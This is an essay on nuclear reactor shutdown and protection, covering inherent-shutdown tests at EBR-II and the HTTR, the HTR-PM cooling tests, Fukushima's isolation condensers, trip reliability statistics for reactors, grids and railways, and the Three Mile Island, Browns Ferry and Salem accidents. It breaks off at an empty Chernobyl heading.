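The Experimental Breeder Reactor II (EBR-II) in Idaho had metal fuel, sat in a large pool of liquid sodium and produced up to 62.5 megawatts of heat. On 3 April 1986, its staff took away its cooling twice, each time while it was running at full power, and let it shut itself down. *Results and Implications of the EBR-II Inherent Safety Demonstration Tests* (Planchon, Golden and colleagues, 1987) describes how the staff ran the tests.

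For the first test, the staff bypassed the trips that respond to a loss of flow and switched off the main pumps, which took about 95 seconds to stop. The sodium in the core heated up, the core materials expanded and reactivity fell. Temperatures peaked after about 90 seconds and then dropped as fission power fell towards zero, according to Chang, Mohr and colleagues in *Plant Inherent Control Testing in EBR-II*.

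The hottest fuel cladding was predicted to reach 802°C, including an allowance for uncertainty, which was above the usual limit of 715°C for faults expected in a plant's lifetime. Argonne had justified a temporary higher limit by heating fuel in furnaces and running one test assembly hot until it leaked. Measured coolant temperatures agreed well with the predictions, and the reactor suffered no damage. In another full-power test, the pumps slowed over 300 seconds, which lowered the predicted peak to 672°C.

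In the second test of the day, the pumps kept sodium moving through the core, but the staff stopped the secondary loop that carries heat to the steam plant. The pool warmed, and the power fell without the core outlet temperature overshooting. The normal trips on temperature, power and flow stayed in service.

Chang and colleagues give an equation that explains both results:

δρ = A δP + B δ(P/F) + C δT

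Here P is power and F is coolant flow, both as fractions of their full values, and T is the temperature of the sodium entering the core. All three coefficients are negative. In the second test F stayed at 1, so reducing the power from 1 to 0 returned A + B of reactivity, about 0.30 dollars. One dollar is the reactivity that makes a reactor prompt critical. Each degree of warming at the inlet removed about 0.007 dollars. The reactor should therefore shut down after the inlet warms by 0.30/0.007, or about 43 degrees, and the measured warming was 42 to 45 degrees.

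In the first test, the inlet temperature changed little, so the other two terms had to balance. As P approaches zero, this gives P/F = 1 + A/B. At least 85 percent of the power effect at EBR-II came from B, which makes A/B at most 0.15/0.85, or 0.18. The sodium normally warms by 102 degrees in the core, and P/F largely determines this rise. The outlet should therefore settle only about 18 degrees above its normal temperature. The temporary peak was higher because the flow fell faster than the power at first, which is why pumps that slow down more gradually help.

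Metal fuel was essential to this. It conducts heat so well that it is not much hotter than the sodium around it, so it adds little reactivity as the power drops. Oxide fuel, which most power reactors use, runs much hotter inside. As it cools, the Doppler effect adds reactivity, and the coolant has to heat up further to cancel it. If oxide fuel made A + B four times as large, with the same C, the pool would have to warm by about 170 degrees instead of 43. Planchon and colleagues expected oxide cores to respond much less favourably to both kinds of fault.

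During the loss-of-flow test at EBR-II, a special trip remained ready to drop the rods if the core overheated. It needed matching signals from two of its four channels. Popular accounts leave this trip out. Idaho National Laboratory's *1986 Integral Fast Reactor Safety Demonstration* describes operators taking the shutdown systems out of service. Sumner and Wei (2012), in *Benchmark Specifications and Data Requirements for EBR-II Shutdown Heat Removal Tests*, also write that the staff disabled the plant protection system for the test.

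Argonne also cut power to the rod motors, because calculations indicated that a rod moving out by mistake during the loss-of-flow test could easily overpower the feedback. If the pumps had stopped abruptly at high power, the feedback alone would not have kept temperatures within limits. The special trip never had to act, so the result is valid, but only for pumps that slow down gradually and rods that stay still.

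Argonne later released the data so that others could test their computer models. Caron, Bonifetto and colleagues (2018), in *Full-core coupled neutronic/thermal-hydraulic modelling*, used the data to test a model that includes the Doppler effect and the density of the sodium but not the deformation of the structure, although Planchon and colleagues attribute the shutdown mainly to thermal expansion. A good reason to test at full scale is that a model may have to leave out part of the mechanism that makes a design safe.

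### Two helium-cooled reactors

China's HTR-PM has two reactors, each able to produce 250 megawatts of heat. Helium cools them, and their fuel is graphite balls filled with tiny coated particles of uranium oxide. Tsinghua University, which led the design, tested one reactor on 13 August 2023 and the other on 1 September, each starting at 200 megawatts. Staff cut power to the helium blowers and feedwater pumps and isolated the steam generators. Duckett reports in *Chinese nuclear reactor completes world-first passive cooling test* that the temperature rose to about 900°C, well below the fuel's limit of 1,620°C, then fell and levelled off during 50 hours of monitoring.

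GRS reports that the loss of power in the tests triggered a scram and that the shutdown rods went in. Feedback helped, but the tests can't separate its effect from that of the rods. Press coverage still often presented the tests as a reactor shutting itself down. Nuclear Engineering International, for example, wrote that the reactors had moderated their own nuclear reactions. The tests do provide strong evidence that a commercial-scale reactor of this type can remove its decay heat without pumps.

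A Japanese test comes closer to the popular description. The HTTR is a 30-megawatt helium-cooled research reactor with fuel in graphite blocks. *Achievement of Safety Demonstration Tests Using HTTR* (Nagasumi, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a test on 28 March 2024 in which staff stopped all the helium circulators at full power and held the control rods in place. They had changed the trip setpoint for high outlet temperature and delayed two other trips so that none of the three would interrupt the test.

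The power dropped below 1 percent in about 13 minutes. But around 14 hours after the start, the chain reaction resumed by itself because the core had cooled and xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, had been decaying. The power rose to about 2.5 percent and then settled at 1.2 percent, or 0.36 megawatts. Water-cooled panels around the reactor vessel could remove more heat than that, so the reactor was stable, although the chain reaction continued. A manual scram ended the test after 16.5 hours.

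The staff did not measure the fuel temperature directly. Earlier calculations indicated that it would rise by a few tens of degrees and stay below its normal limit of 1,495°C. The panels also depended on circulating water. OECD NEA's *Loss of forced coolant LOFC joint project extended to 2027* lists a test without that cooling as well, but from only 9 megawatts.

### Faults and designs that the tests did not cover

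Both EBR-II and the HTTR lost cooling while the control rods stayed still. A rod moving out is a different kind of fault because it adds reactivity. In earlier HTTR experiments, operators withdrew the central pair of rods by up to 40 millimetres with the reactor at 80 percent power. The power rose, peaked and settled at a higher level than before. Feedback limited the surge but, with the cooling still running, did not shut the reactor down. A larger withdrawal would have added more heat. Chang and colleagues left rod-withdrawal faults at EBR-II to future work, but suggested giving the rods less reactivity to begin with so that a withdrawn rod could do less harm.

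Size also matters, because a core with every dimension doubled and the same power density produces eight times as much heat but has only four times the surface through which to lose it. HTR-PM avoids this problem with a power density about one-thirtieth of a pressurized water reactor's. Its electricity costs about 20 percent more, according to Chinese researchers cited in Power Magazine's *Nuclear Milestone*, who expect mass production to close the gap.

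A few tests also reveal little about the effects of ageing. Fuel changes as it burns, and parts of the core may bend or swell, which alters the feedback coefficients. At EBR-II, staff measured the feedback again shortly before the final tests, and Planchon and colleagues recommended the same kind of check for new plants. The check involves a small change in flow or inlet temperature and puts little strain on the reactor. Repeating it throughout a plant's life would probably be more useful than a single dramatic demonstration.

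There were also few tests. EBR-II underwent 19 loss-of-flow tests without a scram, most at reduced power. Even if these were independent trials of one system, 19 straight successes would be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a failure rate of up to about 15 percent. The case for inherent shutdown therefore depends on the physics and on how well the predictions matched the measurements.

Loss-of-cooling tests do not cover some other hazards of helium-cooled reactors. GRS warns that water could leak into the core from the steam generator, where the pressure is higher. The water would raise the reactivity and corrode the graphite, and it could open the safety valves. Air can also damage the graphite, although GRS considers a large early inflow unlikely because it would require two leaks at once.

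### How passive cooling can fail

Natural circulation works because hot fluid is lighter than cold fluid, but the resulting force is weak. If the water on the hot side of a 10-metre-high loop is 50 kilograms per cubic metre lighter, the driving pressure is 50 × 9.8 × 10 = 4,900 pascals, about a twentieth of atmospheric pressure. A main coolant pump in a pressurized water reactor supplies more than a hundred times as much. A partly closed valve or a pocket of gas at the top of the loop can therefore stop natural circulation, even where a pump might overcome it. In helium-cooled reactors, even the width of the gaps between graphite blocks affects the flow.

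Many passive systems also have valves that must move. Unit 1 at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan had two isolation condensers to remove decay heat. Steam rose from the reactor into tubes inside a tank of water, where it condensed, and the water flowed back by gravity. The system needed no pump, but each condenser had four motor-driven valves, two inside the containment and two outside.

After the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the reactor tripped and both condensers started automatically. They cooled the reactor faster than its limit of 55°C per hour, so the operators stopped them and then ran one intermittently by opening and closing a single valve. The tsunami cut off the plant's power about 50 minutes after the earthquake, while that valve was closed.

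The loss of power also caused other valves to close. A detection circuit was supposed to seal the condenser pipes if one broke, to keep radioactive steam from escaping. Its designers had made it fail-safe, so it also signalled the valves to close when it lost power. Investigators could not determine exactly how far the valves inside the containment moved before their own power failed.

The operators had lost most of their instruments. When some battery power returned that evening, they briefly reopened the outer valves, saw little steam coming from the condenser and closed the valves again. Managers at the plant's emergency centre still believed the condenser was working. The fuel began to melt within hours of the tsunami.

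The condenser's valves closed on loss of power, which is the safe response to a broken pipe but was wrong here because the reactor needed cooling. Reactor trips involve less of this conflict, because inserting the control rods is almost always right. For cooling systems, designers have to decide which hazard matters more when the power fails. If the valves had opened on loss of power instead, the condenser would probably have given Unit 1 several more hours, though someone would eventually have had to refill its tank.

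### The AP1000's combination

Westinghouse's AP1000 uses an active protection system to stop the chain reaction and mostly passive equipment to remove the heat afterwards. The NRC training text *Instrumentation and Control Systems* describes four redundant divisions of sensors and logic. A separate, diverse system can also trip the reactor and start some of the cooling. Starting the passive heat exchanger also trips the reactor.

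The heat exchanger sits in a large tank of water inside the containment, and natural circulation carries the reactor's heat to it. The valves that start this flow open if they lose compressed air or their control signal, the opposite of the arrangement at Fukushima. Once the water in the tank boils, the steam condenses on the containment's steel wall and runs back into the tank. Water from a tank on the roof cools the outside of the wall for 72 hours, after which someone has to supply more.

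Some of the equipment needs more than a loss of power to operate. If a pipe breaks, explosive charges have to open large valves so that the pressure falls and water can drain into the reactor, and batteries supply the electrical signal that fires the charges. Much of the AP1000's emergency cooling is category D in the IAEA's terms. This cooling doesn't need the diesel generators and large pumps that older plants depend on after a trip, but it still needs working sensors, logic and valves.

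### Feedback or a trip?

Inherent shutdown is attractive because it has no sensor that can drift, no breaker that can stick and no switch that somebody can leave in the wrong position. It would have worked at Salem if the reactor's physics had been suitable. Planchon and colleagues proposed making feedback the first line of defence against expected equipment failures and keeping the scram as a much simpler backup. Some people also hope to achieve inherent shutdown in AI designs meant to be safe without an external stop.

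A trip can respond to a wider range of faults than feedback can. It can act on a measurement that shows a problem before the fuel gets hot, and it handles both withdrawn rods and failed pumps. The rods also keep the reactor shut down after it has cooled, which feedback did not do at the HTTR. For a reactor with favourable physics, it is best to have both, because they share few causes of failure and feedback limits the damage if the trip fails. The evidence does not support removing the trip, because every full-power test kept some way to scram the reactor.

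Similarly, Section 50.43(e) of the US federal licensing rules requires applicants whose designs use inherent or passive means of safety to show that each safety feature works, through analysis, tests, experience or a combination of these, and to have enough data to check their computer models. Alternatively, they may test a prototype plant. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Domestic Licensing of Production and Utilization Facilities*, as it stood in June 2026, allows the prototype to have additional safety features during the tests, much as EBR-II had its special trip.

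In December 2025, NRC staff completed their safety evaluation for the construction permit of TerraPower's Natrium reactor in Wyoming. Like EBR-II, it uses sodium coolant and metal fuel, but at 840 megawatts of heat it will be more than 13 times as powerful. The design relies on negative feedback but also includes an automatic scram with rods that fall under gravity. TerraPower must make its final safety case for the operating licence, and will have to show that results from small reactors apply to a much larger core.

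## What operating statistics show about missed and false trips

Engineers chose the conditions for the tests at EBR-II and the HTTR, but in ordinary service protective equipment has to respond to whatever goes wrong. Its owners have recorded the results for decades. Missed trips appear in these records only where faults are frequent, as on power grids, so estimates of missed trips for reactors depend largely on calculation.

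### How often reactors trip

NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, a running count by a trade site, lists 779 scrams, or reactor trips, at US power reactors since 2011. Of these, 464 were automatic and operators started the other 315. Excluding the 19 from 2026, which is incomplete, there were 760 in 15 years, or about 51 a year, with a peak of 69 in 2013. The fleet averaged roughly 97 reactors, so each one tripped about once every two years. In the early 1980s, a typical US reactor had several unplanned trips a year.

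Counts of reactor scrams differ because they use different definitions. According to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Scram Trending*, agency staff read each event report and consider whether the chain reaction was running at the time, whether the shutdown was planned, and whether the plant's condition had deteriorated. The NRC also rates plants on unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, about 80 percent of a year. It warns that the two counts overlap but do not match.

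Both counts include trips with a real cause, such as the Hatch trip of April 2026, when the pressure had risen, so neither measures the rate of false trips. A count may fall because of fewer disturbances, fewer faulty sensors or less sensitive setpoints, and less sensitive setpoints would not make a plant safer. US utilities improved their maintenance, their training and the controls that feed water to the reactor during the same decades, so the totals can't show how much each contributed to the decline. The utilities had a strong financial reason to reduce trips. Over the last five years, reactors have taken about 11 days on average to return to full power after a scram, according to NukeWorker, though that includes time to repair whatever caused it.

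### How often a reactor trip would fail

Eide, Beck and colleagues (1998), in *Reliability Study*, estimated the rate of missed trips at Westinghouse reactors from records covering 1984 to 1995. Because they had no complete failure to count, they drew up a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of broken parts that would keep the rods from falling, and estimated each part's failure rate from maintenance reports, tests and real trips. They calculated about 20 missed automatic trips per million demands, or about 5 per million if operators' ability to trip the reactor by hand is included.

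A companion NRC study of General Electric reactors over the same years estimated about 6 missed automatic trips in a million. In another *Reliability Study*, Wierman, Beck and colleagues (2001) applied the method to Combustion Engineering reactors up to 1998 and found broadly similar results. The Westinghouse figure is less than a twentieth of the 5 in 10,000 used earlier to illustrate common-cause failure, mainly because real channels are out of order much less than 1 percent of the time.

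These estimates are reliable only if the fault trees are. The records start in 1984, the year after both trip breakers stuck at Salem. Leaving Salem out is defensible, because the NRC then made Westinghouse plants connect the automatic signal to the breakers' second coil as well. But Salem had shown that a shared cause could defeat the system, and the study contains no comparable event. Including Salem would make the estimated failure rate much higher.

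Testing parts frequently gives some protection against surprises of this kind. At General Electric plants, liquid thread sealant got into the control-rod equipment and caused several significant common-cause failures. The NRC says that requiring plants to test a tenth of their rods every four months helped reveal such problems before they became catastrophic. The same study found that the backup valves may contribute a lot to reliability. In its model, two failed relays out of eight can defeat the trip if the valves are left out, compared with four if they are included. But plants did not have to report failures of these valves to the database the study used, because the valves do not count as safety equipment.

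The studies are also old, and some plants have replaced analog channels with digital ones. The NRC has recently commissioned work on whether operating records can support similar estimates for digital equipment, including estimates of common-cause failures.

### Relays that trip when they should not

Grid relays operate far more often than reactors trip, so there is more data on them. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) counts 19,370 operations of protection systems on the North American transmission grid in 2024 and 1,085 misoperations, a rate of 5.6 percent, down from 6.4 percent in 2020. NERC found the 2024 rate to be a statistically significant improvement on the previous four years.

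People caused a large share of these errors. Incorrect settings accounted for 26 percent of the 2024 total, mistakes left behind after maintenance or construction for 9 percent, and errors in design and in programmed logic for 4 percent each. Relay failures were the other leading cause. ReliabilityFirst could not attribute 17 percent of the misoperations in its region from 2020 to 2024 to either people or equipment. It considers those with no known cause especially likely to happen again, because nobody has fixed the underlying problem.

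Six of the 53 misoperations that WECC recorded on the western grid in the last quarter of 2025, about 11 percent, were failures to trip or slow trips. With so few cases, the true share could be from about 4 to 23 percent. The same quarter had 1,223 operations, so protection failed or was late about once per 200 operations. This rate is higher than the reactor estimates, but the two aren't comparable, because the grid figure includes trips that were merely slow and a neighbouring relay normally clears a fault that the first one misses.

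The misoperation rate can also rise without any relay getting worse, because it is divided by the total number of operations, which depends on the weather. In a quiet winter there are few lightning strikes, so there are few correct trips, but wrong settings and failing parts still cause false ones. This is why the rate in ReliabilityFirst's region is higher in the first and last quarters of the year.

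In the north-eastern region, misoperations rose from 145 to 191 between 2023 and 2024 while operations fell from 1,752 to 1,559, so the misoperation rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent. Had operations stayed the same, the rate would have reached 10.9 percent, so the fall in operations accounts for roughly a third of the increase. NERC attributes part of the rest to flooding, to equipment that misoperated again before its owners had corrected it, and to a change in what one company reports.

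More recent regional figures are mixed. WECC's rate was 4.3 percent in the last quarter of 2025. In Texas, the rate rose from 4.6 percent in 2024 to 6.0 percent in 2025, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance for the Texas Interconnection* (2026).

Misoperations matter more than a rate of 5 or 6 percent suggests. Of the 60 significant transmission events NERC analysed in 2024, 34 involved a misoperation. That share is high partly because one of NERC's criteria for a significant event is an outage of several pieces of equipment that was contrary to design. The share still supports the view that a false trip does most harm when the grid is already in trouble.

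### Red signals and train protection

TPWS brakes a train after its driver has made a mistake, so the number of red signals passed is a poor measure of its value. *Train Protection Strategy* (2024), from RSSB, the British rail industry's safety body, says TPWS has reduced the risk from passed red signals, speeding and collisions with buffer stops by 60 percent, although only about 40 percent of the main-line network has it. The railway fitted it mainly where a mistake is most dangerous, such as at junctions.

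British trains still passed 288 signals at red in the year to March 2024. RSSB ranked 71 of these incidents as potentially significant or severe. RSSB's *SPAD Risk Subgroup* attributes about 30 percent of the remaining risk of train accidents to passed red signals.

The 60 percent is a reduction in modelled risk, meaning the expected harm from accidents given how often each kind of error occurs and how badly it could end. Accidents are too rare to test it. If fatal collisions after a passed red signal happened on average once every five years before TPWS, a 60 percent cut would make that once every 12.5 years. The chance of a decade without one would then be 45 percent, compared with 14 percent if there had been no improvement, so such a decade would favour the claim by only about three to one.

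TPWS also arrived alongside other changes. The *Risk Assessment of the Chiltern Train Protection Strategy* attributes the fall in risk after about 2003 to TPWS "in conjunction with other risk reduction measures". Drivers' training improved after the crashes of the late 1990s, the industry examined risky signals more closely, and stronger trains replaced old ones that crumpled badly in collisions. TPWS itself very likely accounts for a good part of the reduction, since a train that brakes at the signal often stops before it reaches the conflict point. No comparison with an otherwise similar railway supports the exact figure.

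Braking equipment also depends on the wheels gripping the rails. RSSB names slippery rails as a factor in collisions at Salisbury in 2021 and Talerddig in Wales in 2024. The line at Talerddig already had the more advanced European Train Control System.

PTC, the American system, does not yet have a comparable estimate of benefit. It covers nearly 59,000 route miles, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's proposal *Positive Train Control Systems* (2024). The proposal deals with trains that have to run without PTC for a time, for example because the system failed to start up at the beginning of a journey. Any count of accidents on PTC lines therefore includes some trains that were running without protection.

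The clearest recent evidence concerns a gap in what PTC covers. When a train may be approaching another on the same track, its crew must drive at restricted speed, which means slowly enough to stop within half the distance they can see and never above 20 mph. Many PTC systems enforce only the 20 mph limit. The Federal Railroad Administration's *Safety Advisory 2026-01; Restricted Speed* (2026) lists seven collisions between February 2024 and May 2026 in which crews appear to have broken this rule. Five happened at 20 mph or less, where enforcing the limit would not have helped. The agency is concerned that crews have come to treat the enforced limit as the whole rule. Its findings are preliminary, and the advisory does not report for each collision whether PTC was working.

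PTC also makes false trips, stopping or slowing trains unnecessarily. Vieira, Brosseau and colleagues (2026) write in *Positive Train Control (PTC) Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM) Study* that these can significantly disrupt railroads, and they developed methods to measure the disruption from real operating data.

### What false trips do to people

Operators may learn the wrong response from false trips. The best-documented example is safety injection, the automatic pumping of cold water containing boron into a pressurized water reactor that may be losing its coolant. Reviews of plant records from 1969 to 1980 found that many injections at Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox reactors were unnecessary. Operators wanted to end these injections quickly because they had to remove the extra boron before they could restart. NRC's *Issue 8* reports that they usually checked other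 instruments and stopped the injection within 1 to 8 minutes. The agency feared that doing this repeatedly would condition operators to stop an injection that the reactor needed.

After operators made a similar mistake at Three Mile Island, the NRC required every plant to write down the conditions for ending an injection. Even so, operators ended injections after less than two minutes at Surry Unit 2 in Virginia on 26 August 1980 and at H. B. Robinson in South Carolina on 29 January 1981. The NRC doubted that this was long enough to check the conditions thoroughly.

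The Robinson case exposed a flaw in the remedy. The conditions were in the loss-of-coolant procedure, which an operator would open only after deciding that the injection was not spurious. No written criteria covered that decision, so operators still relied on judgement and experience, and their experience was mostly of false alarms.

If 1 injection in 500 is needed, an operator who assumes that every injection is false will be right 499 times out of 500 and will probably retire before that assumption proves wrong. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) found evidence of this kind of conditioning in the laboratory, where most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. The evidence from reactors is thinner. The NRC called the conditioning effect "difficult to quantify", and in the two cases operators acted hastily but did not stop a needed injection.

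Plants can also remove the causes of needless injections. Operators at Babcock & Wilcox plants had been starting injection pumps by hand after every reactor trip, and needless injections fell once they were told to stop. Beaver Valley Unit 1 in Pennsylvania, a Westinghouse plant, proposed replacing several injection signals with a single simpler one. The NRC favoured such changes but closed the issue because it believed its wider programme to improve emergency procedures would deal with it.

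On grids, pressure to restore power has a similar effect. ReliabilityFirst describes a tendency to re-energize equipment quickly after a trip without thorough diagnosis, which leads to repeat misoperations. The PTC collisions suggest the opposite danger, that people rely too much on equipment that usually works.

### How many demands it takes

If a trip fails with probability p on each demand, and demands are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on p is the value at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

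(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which for small p gives p ≈ 3/n

If none of the 464 automatic scrams since 2011 concealed a failure, they show with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 1 trip in 155 fails. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1 in 100,000 fails would take about 300,000 demands with no failures, or about 474,000 with one.

| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free demands needed | Time at 30 a year (US automatic scrams) | Time at 19,370 a year (North American grid protection) |
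|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 10 years | 6 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100 years | 8 weeks |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1,000 years | 1.5 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10,000 years | 15 years |

The table makes both fields look better than they are, because it pools equipment of many designs and ages as if it were one system. As utilities reduce the number of reactor trips, they also have fewer chances to discover hidden faults, so a safer fleet produces less evidence about them.

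Engineers overcome the limit for hardware by testing parts thousands of times and combining the results, as Eide and colleagues did. There is less to combine for software, because its failures come from design errors, not wear. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined this problem in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Some aircraft systems are supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

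They also showed how little a clean record predicts. Suppose an assessor begins with no view about p and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n successes, the chance that the next n demands will also all succeed is

(n + 1)/(2n + 1)

which is close to one half for any large n. A protection program that has handled 1,000 demands without failure therefore has only about an even chance of handling the next 1,000. An assessor who has good reasons to expect a low failure rate can be more confident, but that confidence comes from the reasons and not from the record.

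Simulation can supply demands much faster than real emergencies do. A computer can run 30,000 simulated accidents in a reasonable time, which is enough to test a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 demands. The result holds only if the simulated demands resemble the real ones in kind and frequency, and if nobody changes the program afterwards. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that good engineering practice, experience with earlier products and the use of diverse versions of a program add useful evidence, but not enough to validate the most extreme reliability requirements for complex software.

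## Inquiries into reactor accidents

Reactor trips fail too rarely for operating statistics to show why they fail or how people respond, so that detail comes from accident inquiries. Investigators examined four events between 1979 and 1986 especially closely. At Three Mile Island, the reactor tripped on time, but its core still melted. At Browns Ferry and Salem, the trip failed, but operators still shut the reactor down. At Chernobyl, the shutdown itself probably set off the explosion.

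### Three Mile Island

Early on 28 March 1979, Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania was running at 97 percent power when the pumps that fed water to its steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the water in the reactor grew hotter and expanded, and the pressure rose. A relief valve opened to let out steam, as designed, and the reactor shut down automatically.

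| Time after the pumps stopped | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 seconds | The reactor trips automatically |
| 13 seconds | The pressure is low enough for the relief valve to close, but it sticks open |
| 2 minutes | Two emergency injection pumps start automatically and supply about 1,000 gallons a minute |
| 4.5 minutes | An operator stops one pump and cuts the other to under 100 gallons a minute |
| 5.5 minutes | Water in the reactor starts to boil |
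| 1 hour 13 minutes to 1 hour 40 minutes | Operators switch off the four main coolant pumps, which are shaking because they are pumping steam as well as water |
| 2 hours 22 minutes | Operators close a backup valve, which ends the leak |
| About 3 hours 20 minutes | Operators restart full injection, but only for 18 minutes |

The trip ended the chain reaction almost at once. An hour later, decay heat was still roughly 50 megawatts, and only water could carry it away. In the first 100 minutes, about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of the water in the reactor's cooling system, escaped through the stuck valve and a drain line. The loss averaged 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps could have added water three times as fast as that, but after the operators cut the flow, the pumps replaced less than a third of the loss.

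This rough balance ignores changes in the leak rate, but it agrees with the official inquiry. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), often called the Kemeny Commission, found that full injection would have prevented core damage even with the valve stuck open.

The accident is a poor example of automatic protection that people could not override. The trip worked, and the emergency cooling started automatically. The reactor lost its cooling because the operators then turned the pumps down, which the rule that a protective action must run to completion did not stop them from doing.

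### Why the operators cut the cooling

The operators had no direct measurement of how much water covered the fuel. They judged it from the water level in the pressurizer, a tank with a cushion of steam at the top that absorbs changes in the water's volume. If water fills the whole tank, which operators call "going solid", the pressure becomes hard to control and may damage the equipment. Their training had taught them to prevent this.

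A high water level in the pressurizer normally means that the reactor has plenty of water. In this accident, the level rose while the reactor was losing water. The stuck valve was at the top of the pressurizer and drew water up into it. As the pressure fell, water around the fuel began to boil, and the steam pushed still more water into the pressurizer. Edward Frederick, the operator who cut the flow, later testified that the rising level had convinced him that the injection was excessive.

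Other instruments could have alerted the operator to his mistake, but each had a problem. A light on the control panel went out when the relief valve lost the power that held it open. The Kemeny Commission found that this showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The pipe below the valve reached 285°F, and one procedure treated 200°F as a sign of an open valve. But a valve there had been leaking slightly for some time, so the operators were used to readings near 200°F and attributed the higher readings to leftover heat. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident. The operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones, and the printer that listed the alarms fell more than an hour behind.

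The crew should still have recognized from the falling pressure and steady temperature that the reactor was losing water, but their training had not prepared them to do so. George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, arrived 45 minutes into the accident and was also puzzled, because he had never seen a high level and a low pressure together. His confusion suggests that the mistake was not peculiar to the crew.

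A similar event had happened in September 1977 at Davis-Besse in Ohio, another Babcock & Wilcox reactor. A relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection. The reactor was at only 9 percent power, and operators closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so there was no serious damage. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in an internal memorandum that the same event at full power would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised similar concerns. None of these warnings reached the plants' operators before Three Mile Island.

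Other investigators named operator error as the fundamental cause. The Kemeny Commission agreed that the operators could have prevented the damage, but it traced their mistakes to poor training, confusing procedures and the failure to pass on the lesson of Davis-Besse. It also criticized regulators for concentrating on the sudden break of a very large pipe, which only automatic equipment can handle. Small leaks are more likely and develop slowly, so their outcome depends much more on people.

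A lock that kept the injection pumps at full flow would have saved this core. But it would also have kept them running after every false start, and false starts were common enough that operators had learned to end injections quickly. A short lock would not have helped, because the crew misread the water level for more than two hours. They needed a measurement that stayed reliable during a leak. US plants later added displays of how far the reactor's water is below its boiling point, a margin that disappeared within six minutes at Three Mile Island.

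### Browns Ferry

On 28 June 1980, operators at Browns Ferry Unit 3 in Alabama were shutting the reactor down to repair a leak. They reduced power to about 30 percent and then tripped the reactor by hand, which was the normal way to finish. All the control rods on the west side of the core went in, but on the east side, 76 of the core's 185 rods stopped partway, according to NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17* (1980).

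The rods displace water into a separate receiving volume on each side of the reactor, and the east one was already partly full. Each reset let some of the water drain, and the next trip drove the rods further in.

| Attempt | Time | Draining beforehand | Rods not fully in afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 01:31:16 | None | 76 |
| Second | 01:37:20 | 94 seconds | 59 |
| Third | 01:39:12 | 53 seconds | 47 |
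| Fourth | 01:45:17 | 160 seconds | 0 |

The trip for high water in the receiving volume should have prevented this. It gave no warning, apparently because its level switches were in a separate tank, joined to the east side's pipes by a two-inch drain line. The designers, like the operators at Three Mile Island, had relied on the water level in one place to judge how much water was in another.

After the first attempt, the same trip detected high water and would have prevented a reset, so the operators had to bypass it before they could drain the volume and try again. They also tried to drive the rods in individually, but were blocked by an interlock designed to enforce a fixed sequence of rod movements at low power. With so many rods out of sequence, it prevented the operators from selecting any rod, even to insert it.

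The fourth trip was automatic, triggered when an operator switched the bypass off while the water level was still high. NRC inspectors concluded that it succeeded where the manual trips had failed because the water had drained for longer, and that a manual trip at that moment would have worked just as well.

Lochbaum (2018) writes in *Anticipated Transient Without Scram* that the reactor continued operating at lower power after the first attempt to shut it down. But the inspectors who examined the neutron readings found that the first attempt had ended the chain reaction in the core as a whole, although they could not rule out that it continued in small areas. The fuel on the east side was producing less than 1 percent of its full-power heat. The operators still had a separate system for injecting boron, which they did not need.

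Investigators never found out why the water was there. They cut the pipes open in several places and found no obstruction. Three weeks after the event, the best estimate in the NRC's *IE Bulletin No. 80-17, Supplement No. 1* (1980) was still that something had blocked the vent or drain.

### Salem

When the trip breakers at Salem Unit 1 stuck in February 1983, the manual switch could still open them through their second coils, but only if someone decided to use it.

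On 22 February, the reactor was starting up and had reached 20 percent power when an electrical fault disabled some of its equipment. Water levels in the steam generators fell quickly, so the operators decided to trip the reactor. The automatic system happened to signal a trip at almost the same moment. The manual trip followed about 3 seconds later, according to NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, even though an operator pulled the handle off the switch and had to put it back. Because the two signals came so close together, nobody noticed that the automatic trip had failed.

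Three days later, with the reactor at 12 percent power, the operators tripped it manually 25 seconds after the automatic signal. Indicators in the control room showed that the protection system had ordered a trip, but the operators "neither understood nor trusted the indications" (Dircks, 1983, *Salem Restart Status Report*). They checked the state of the plant themselves and decided that it needed a trip. They realized only about half an hour later that the automatic trip had failed.

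The operators therefore rescued the reactor both times without knowing that it needed rescuing. They had measurements of the plant itself, and shutting down was the right response to a falling water level whatever the protection system was doing. They also had some time. In the worst comparable fault the NRC considered, a complete loss of feedwater, the pressure would stay within design limits even if the reactor kept running, as long as somebody tripped the turbine within about a minute and a half.

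The NRC later estimated a 2.3 in 1,000 chance of core damage for each event. Its model assumed that operators fail to trip the reactor by hand 1 time in 10, which implies a chance of about 2.3 in 100 without a manual trip. Both figures are probably too high for Salem, because the model assumed that the reactor would need more emergency cooling and relief valves than it might have needed at such low power.

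Breakers at the plant had failed before. One on the neighbouring Unit 2 failed a test in August 1982, and one failed during a real trip on 6 January 1983. Maintenance staff then cleaned and lubricated the breakers on Unit 1, but the job was classed as unrelated to safety in the work orders, so it received no quality check. The staff also did not follow the manufacturer's latest instructions, and the wrong lubricant may have caused corrosion. The NRC had warned plants of closely related problems in bulletins in 1977 and 1979. Both Unit 1 breakers still opened correctly on 20 February, two days before they stuck.

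### Chernobyl

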